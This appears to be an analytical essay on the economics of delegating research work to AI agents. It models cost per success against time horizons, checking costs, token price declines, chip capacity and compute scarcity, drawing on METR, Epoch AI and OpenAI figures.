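Better models probably matter more, because they make it worthwhile to delegate work that people used to do themselves. OpenAI makes this argument to its customers. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, which cost $900 at $150 an hour. Each attempt by an agent costs $30 in tokens and $100 of the researcher's time to check. At OpenAI's March success rate of 13 percent, a success costs $1,000 on average, so it is cheaper for the researcher to do the task. At its October rate of 35 percent, a success costs $371, and delegating is cheaper. Spending on agents for such tasks would go from nothing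 to a substantial sum without any change in the price of tokens.

Halving the token cost to $15 would save much less than raising the success rate from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warns in *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) that a cheaper model may also need more attempts, more time or more human review.

Harder tasks also use far more tokens. By AISI's rule of thumb, a week-long task uses around a thousand times as many tokens as an hour-long one. At the average price per token in the earlier 100-step example, ten one-hour tasks that use 2 million tokens each would cost about $16 in total. Replacing one of them with a week-long project that uses 2 billion tokens would raise the total to about $1,600. A small change in what people delegate can therefore increase spending by more than years of falling prices reduce it.

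People are delegating longer tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. By May the share was about a quarter. A language model estimated the task lengths, so the trend is more reliable than the exact share.

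Running several agents at once multiplies the bill again. In October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running simultaneously. As early as June, the heaviest 1 percent of the company's daily Codex users regularly generated over 60 hours of agent work a day, which would take at least three agents working in parallel.

In an extreme case, Peter Steinberger, who created the OpenClaw scaffold and now works at OpenAI, ran about 100 copies of Codex on a software project. They used $1.3 million of tokens in 30 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. OpenAI covered the bill. Each agent used about $430 of tokens a day, less than the median OpenAI researcher used in August. Together they sent about 250,000 requests a day, more than CERIT-SC handled for all its users.

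Longer running time explains only part of the recent growth in OpenAI's spending. Between August and October, the median researcher's spending rose fourfold, while average running time rose only 1.8-fold. If the median researcher's running time grew as fast as the average, each hour of agent work became about 2.2 times as expensive. OpenAI says possible reasons for the rise include a shift to more expensive models and changes in the models' behaviour and scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release at the start of September, costs five times as much per token as GPT-6.1 Sol. The price of the abilities models had last year may have kept falling even as spending rose, because researchers were paying for new abilities.

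### Data that would separate the causes

A laboratory could measure how much each cause contributes by recording the length, token use and price of every task that its researchers delegate. Daily spending is then

tasks × human hours per task × tokens per human hour × price per token

where human hours are the time a person would need. Here is an invented example for one researcher:

| | January | October | Growth |
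|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 5 | 20 | 4-fold |
| Human hours per task | 0.5 | 2 | 4-fold |
| Tokens per human hour | 2 million | 10 million | 5-fold |
| Price per million tokens | $1.00 | $1.50 | 1.5-fold |
| Daily spending | $5 | $600 | 120-fold |

The researcher is delegating 16 times as much work, and each hour of it costs 7.5 times as much, up from $2 to $15. The increase in work could be good news, since the agents are taking on more, but the increase in hourly cost is the kind Ord was worried about. OpenAI's published medians combine the two, so they can't show whether agents are becoming worse value. That would require separate figures for each, along with records of failures and the time people spend on supervision, because 20 delegated tasks are worth little if most of them fail.

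Even complete records wouldn't show why people delegated more. To find out, a laboratory could give randomly chosen teams a lower internal price or a larger token budget while everyone used the same model. The difference in usage would show how strongly people respond to price.

Random assignment can also isolate the effect of a better model on spending, as in METR's November pilot. Because the task was fixed, harder work couldn't explain a difference in the groups' token bills. Letting both groups choose their own tasks afterwards would show how much more people attempt with a better model.

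## When automated research would become economically routine

If nobody had to check its work, an agent that costs 3 percent as much as a person per attempt would be cheaper than a person on tasks up to about five times its time horizon. An hour of checking per attempt can lower that limit to about three times the horizon, and making tokens free would reverse less than half of the drop. The costs of checking and experiments are falling much more slowly than the cost of tokens, so they will probably determine when laboratories routinely hand research over to agents.

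### The longest task worth giving to an agent

Ord's half-life paper proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, where the hours are those a person would need. An agent with a 4-hour horizon then completes half of 4-hour tasks, a quarter of 8-hour tasks and an eighth of 12-hour tasks. For a task of t hours and a time horizon of h hours,

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Let c be what the agent spends per attempt for each hour of human work in the task, and w the person's hourly wage. An attempt costs c × t, and one success takes 2^(t/h) attempts on average, so

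cost per success = c × t × 2^(t/h)

The person costs w × t. The agent is therefore cheaper when

t < h × log₂(w/c)

At the 3 percent cost ratio from METR's software tasks, w/c is about 33, slightly more than 2^5, so the limit is about five horizons. With a 4-hour horizon and a wage of $150 an hour, c is $4.50 an hour and the limit is about 20 hours. Only 3 percent of attempts succeed at that length, so the customer pays for about 33 attempts at about $91 each, or about $3,000 in total, to save $3,000 worth of a person's time.

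Cheaper tokens extend this range slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the price. Each halving of the price, c, adds one time horizon to the limit. Epoch AI estimates that prices fall 13-fold in a year, which would add 3.7 horizons and raise the limit from 20 hours to 35. Doubling the time horizon would raise it to 40 hours, and in METR's data the horizon has recently doubled in little more than three months.

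### The cost of checking

A person usually has to look at each attempt to find out whether it succeeded. If that takes k hours, the cost per success becomes

(c × t + w × k) × 2^(t/h)

The next table uses the same agent and wage, with one hour of checking per attempt.

| Task length | Success rate | Agent, no checking | Agent, with checking | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | $5 | $184 | $150 |
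| 4 hours | 50% | $36 | $336 | $600 |
| 8 hours | 25% | $144 | $744 | $1,200 |
| 12 hours | 12.5% | $432 | $1,632 | $1,800 |
| 16 hours | 6.3% | $1,152 | $3,552 | $2,400 |
| 20 hours | 3.1% | $2,880 | $7,680 | $3,000 |

The agent is still cheaper than a human on a 12-hour task but more expensive on a 16-hour one, and the upper limit is just under 13 hours. It is also more expensive on very short tasks, because spending an hour checking a one-hour task takes as long as doing it. If tokens were free, the upper limit would rise only to 16 hours. Doubling the agent's time horizon to 8 hours would raise it to 32.

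Checking a long project probably takes longer than checking a short one. If it takes a fixed share f of the task's length, the limit is

t < h × log₂(1 / (c/w + f))

If an agent costs 3 percent as much as a person doing the same task, and checking its work takes a fifth of the task's length, the longest task worth giving it is about 2.1 times its time horizon. For a 40-hour project, the agent would need a horizon of about 19 hours. METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, even for software tasks.

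These formulas assume that the checker never makes a mistake. Suppose it passes every good result and 5 percent of the bad ones. On 4-hour tasks, where half the attempts are good, about 5 percent of the accepted results are bad. On 20-hour tasks, about 60 percent are bad, because good results are rare. Repeated attempts at tasks far beyond an agent's horizon are therefore risky unless the checker is almost perfect, as it is for a formal proof.

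Checking also limits how much work one person can get from agents. The amount of human work that an agent replaces for each hour of checking is

t × 2^(−t/h) / k

The amount of work a researcher gets from agents per hour of checking is highest for tasks about 1.4 times as long as the agent's horizon. It then equals 0.53 × h/k, where h is the horizon and k is the time needed to check each task, both in hours. With a 4-hour horizon and one hour of checking per task, a researcher who spends 20 hours a week on checks gets at most 42 hours of work from agents, however cheap the tokens are. With a 40-hour horizon and the same checking time, the researcher could get more than 400.

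In AI research, a shortage of checking would widen the oversight gap, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Agents could contribute by producing more code, experiments and decisions than people can review. A company that employs fewer researchers would have fewer people to review the work, and those who remain could lose the detailed knowledge needed to notice errors. But automation could also free researchers from routine coding, and agents leave extensive logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's.

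There is little evidence on which effect is larger. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies record how their researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as computing, rather than labour. Records of time spent on review would give realistic values for k.

### If agents become more reliable as they go

The assumption of a constant failure rate matters most on long tasks. Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. In terms of the time horizon, the curve is

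success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is the constant-failure-rate model. When κ is below 1, the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Hamilton estimated κ at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right about the declining failure rate.

Without checking, the break-even condition becomes

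t < h × (log₂(w/c))^(1/κ)

The next table shows how much depends on κ at a cost ratio of 3 percent.

| κ | Success at 2 horizons | Success at 10 horizons | Longest task worth delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25% | 0.1% | 5 horizons |
| 0.9 | 27% | 0.4% | 6 horizons |
| 0.7 | 32% | 3.1% | 10 horizons |
| 0.6 | 35% | 6.3% | 15 horizons |

Both curves fit the available data about equally well. They are close together at two horizons and far apart at ten, where there are very few measurements. In the example with one hour of checking, a κ of 0.7 would raise the limit from 13 hours to about 28.

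Hamilton saw no sign that larger models have a lower κ, although the estimates are noisy and cover few models. One possible explanation is that a model's weights don't change while it works, so an agent only accumulates a longer record to reread, whereas a person gets better at a project after two weeks on it. If that is the reason, agents that could learn while working would become economical on long tasks much sooner than expected from longer horizons alone.

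### Assumptions that could fail

Both curves are calculated as if every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success. METR's repeated runs with GPT-5 contradict this, since the agent always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length. In the extreme case, an agent with a 4-hour horizon always solves half of all 4-hour tasks and never solves the rest. A customer who can't tell in advance which tasks the agent will solve should pay for one attempt at each and give the failures to a person. Excluding the cost of checking, the average is $18 for the attempt plus half of the person's $600, or $318 per task. That saves 47 percent, compared with 94 percent if further attempts could solve the failed tasks.

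The formulas also hold c constant, so a task that is twice as long costs twice as much per attempt. The reanalysis of METR's records found no rise in the cost ratio on longer tasks, but those tasks were much shorter than a research project. AISI's rule of thumb is that a week's work takes about a thousand times as many tokens as an hour's. For a 40-hour week, the agent would then cost 25 times as much per hour of task length, and a ratio of 3 percent would become 75 percent. At that ratio, the agent is cheaper only on tasks shorter than 0.4 horizons, even without checking.

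Other omissions make the formulas overestimate the cost. A failed attempt may end early and cost less than a full one, or leave code that a person can finish. Customers can also split a long task and check each piece before starting the next. At a constant failure rate, the example agent spends $6,912 on tokens per success if it attempts a 24-hour task in one go, but $153 if the task is split into twelve 2-hour pieces. Half an hour of checking for each attempt at a piece brings the total to about $1,430, compared with $3,600 for a person to do the whole task.

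Splitting a task into pieces saves money when the work is checked between pieces, since an unchecked mistake in one piece still ruins the whole. This works well in software, where a program can often test each piece. It is harder in research, because the right next step may depend on the last result, and a flawed choice of question can pass every small test.

### From a first success to an affordable one

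Agents may first manage a task at a price that nobody would pay regularly. Let R be the agent's cost per success divided by what a person would cost, and g the factor by which the agent's cost falls each year. After y years the ratio is R/g^y. It reaches 1 after

delay = ln(R) / ln(g) years

The next table applies this to yearly declines from the earlier estimates.

| First success costs | Price falls 1.7-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 13-fold a year |
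|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much as a person | 1.3 years | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 times as much | 4.3 years | 1.4 years | 11 months |
| 100 times as much | 8.7 years | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |

If prices keep falling quickly, the delay is short even when the first success is very expensive, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the initial cost. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post on Epoch AI's reply to Ord, gives the example of a task that costs $50,000 today, $5,000 in a year and $500 a year after that. If a person would charge $2,500 for the task, the agent becomes competitive after 1.3 years at that rate, or after 1.9 years if the price falls fivefold a year.

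New abilities may become affordable sooner than the average rate of price decline implies, because in Epoch AI's index the price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. If the yearly decline eases steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, the cost of a task that AI first completes at ten times the human price would fall to the human price in about seven months.

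By the same formula, the delay between a record and its affordable use stays constant if each new ability arrives at the same R. If R grows by a factor r each year, the delay lengthens by ln(r)/ln(g) years every year. With R tripling and prices falling 13-fold each year, the delay would grow by about five months a year, or 1.7 years after four years. Ord's concern corresponds to a growing R. The flat cost ratio in the reanalysis of METR's data corresponds to r = 1, though only for software tasks of up to several hours.

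### What experiments do to the delay

The delay formula works only if the whole bill falls at the rate g. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs in METR's speedrun test. Take a $10,000 run with $8,000 of experiments and $2,000 of tokens. A tenfold fall in token prices reduces the total to $8,200, a saving of 18 percent, and free tokens would save only 20 percent. In general, if tokens are a share s of the bill and their price falls by a factor g, the bill shrinks to

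1 − s + s/g

of its former size.

Suppose people could get the same result for $5,000, including their own experiments. The agent costs twice as much, so the simple formula predicts that it will match their cost in about three months if costs fall 13-fold a year. But falling token prices alone can't bring the agent's total cost below $8,000. If the price of GPU computation also falls by 30 percent a year, the total reaches $5,000 after about 16 months.

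GPU prices can also rise. Rental prices for Nvidia's Blackwell chips nearly doubled during the 2026 shortage, according to the newsletter FutureParty. A doubling would raise the cost of the experiments in this example to $16,000, outweighing any saving on tokens. In sciences that need laboratory work, materials and instruments may not get cheaper.

A model with better judgement can reduce the cost of experiments even when GPU prices don't fall, as happened in Prime Intellect's tests. For research with large experiments, a more expensive model can therefore break even sooner than a cheaper one would.

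### How many agents the chips could run

Routine use also needs enough chips. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents could run on the AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027. Production of these chips depends on scarce high-bandwidth memory, so Li and Bye start from projected memory shipments, convert them into a number of GPUs, and multiply by how many agents each GPU can run at once.

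Stewart reports a result of about 30 million to 170 million agents running simultaneously on leading models. Running day and night, they would work as many hours a week as roughly 140 million to 720 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Delays in building data centres could mean that all of these numbers are reached later.

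Li and Bye also calculate that if a fifth of this computing power served paying customers at current API prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Stewart gives a figure of 30 million to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5. If the revenue estimate refers to a fifth of those agents, running one continuously costs its user about $440,000 a year, or $50 an hour. That is a third of the $150 an hour that METR assumes for a junior AI researcher, but it excludes the cost of experiments and of checking the agent's work.

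An hour of an agent's running time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a person's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models were given tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Capacity is also growing quickly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates growth for the year to mid-2026 by combining chip sales with a new index of how well each chip runs models. Inference capacity grew faster than raw computing capacity largely because of newer chips, since running an agent depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI expects this pace to slow. According to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024,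 down from a surge in 2023.

The chips already in service at the end of 2025 could support far fewer agents. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Emberson and Sevilla estimate that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, the main Blackwell systems, could generate 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second running a model like Kimi K2.6. The low end applies to requests with very long inputs, which are typical of agents. At 35 tokens a second per agent, the minimum speed in the estimate, the low end would support about 14 million agents. The GB200 and GB300 chips made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

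### Whether scarcity could hold prices up

Demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold a year in May 2026, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold, according to the same analysis. Emberson and Sevilla expect such a gap to raise the price of the best models while everyday users move to smaller ones. They stress that the demand figures are rough. Token totals mix large and small models, and a customer who switches to a small model once it is good enough uses fewer chips for the same work.

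There are signs of a compute shortage. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that developers took Anthropic's usage limits as evidence of one, and the chip manufacturer TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026 while customers were still asking for more. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an interview summarised in Zhang's *SemiAnalysis最新访谈* that memory prices have risen fourfold and may double or triple again.

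Dylan Patel expects the chip shortage to last because each new model adds useful tasks faster than the industry adds chips. SemiAnalysis's own spending fits this pattern. Its AI bill falls for about a week after a better model comes out, since the model needs fewer tokens, and then rises as staff find tasks that were previously out of reach. In another interview, reported by Long Yue in *SemiAnalysis创始人*, Patel says the cost of running models of equal quality falls about 60-fold a year. Chips can therefore remain scarce while the price of a given level of ability falls steeply.

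Scarcity delays the break-even date only modestly if the price of a given level of AI ability keeps falling. A shortage that doubles this price postpones the date by ln(2)/ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which the price falls each year. The delay is three months at a 13-fold yearly decline and five months at a fivefold decline. Scarcity matters more for experiments, because a doubling of GPU rental prices takes about two years to reverse if they fall 30 percent a year.

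The shortage may also affect some buyers more than others. Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dylan Patel* (2026) includes the argument that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. University groups would then pay more for the GPUs their agents need, even as the agents' tokens got cheaper. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that lack of money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading companies.

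Prices could also drop sharply without any technical progress. Li and Bye warn that the supply of agents may outgrow demand. Dylan Patel says Anthropic's gross margin is above 70 percent, which would put its direct costs below 30 percent of revenue. If so, a price war could cut prices more than threefold before the company lost money serving customers.

### Forecasts that depend on running costs

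Some forecasts treat the cost of running agents as minor. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use only 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Similarly, *counting agis* cites an estimate that the developer of GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of the model at once, each producing ten words a second. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that the resources used to train a powerful model could later run millions of copies of it.

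The number of copies in AI 2027 is arithmetically plausible. A million copies at 500 words a second would produce about 670 million tokens a second. If Emberson and Sevilla's low estimate is scaled up to include other chips and then grows 3.4-fold a year for two years, world capacity would reach about 14 billion tokens a second for a model like Kimi K2.6. If the company had a quarter of that (an illustrative share), 6 percent of its capacity would produce about 220 million tokens a second. Specialised chips and more efficient models would have to triple that output, or more than triple it if the superintelligent model were larger than Kimi K2.6.

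Ord's argument implies that automated research would become routine later, even with the same chips, because the first successes would be expensive. Epoch AI's reply implies only a short delay.

These forecasts differ in how much computation they assume one successful result needs when the ability first appears. If the ability comes from training, each result takes an ordinary number of tokens, and the company can run a huge workforce almost immediately. If each result takes a thousand times as many tokens, a million copies do only the work that a thousand would do at the ordinary number. At a 13-fold yearly decline, making up the difference would take 2.7 years.

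For software tasks of a few hours, the evidence supports the view that running costs are minor, because agents typically cost a few percent of an engineer's wage. Comparable evidence does not yet exist for open-ended research. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed, either with money left or after spending their whole budget, so R has no finite value there and the delay can't start to shrink. The date of a first acceptable result depends on when models improve, and can't be predicted from price trends.

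The number of copies is also a poor guide to how fast research would go. AI 2027 expects a company to shift more of its computing power towards research automation, which could be used to run experiments, but a million fast agents would produce far more results than people could check. If each attempt took an hour to check, a thousand reviewers working 40-hour weeks could check 40,000 attempts a week, so each of the million agents would get a human review about once every 25 weeks.
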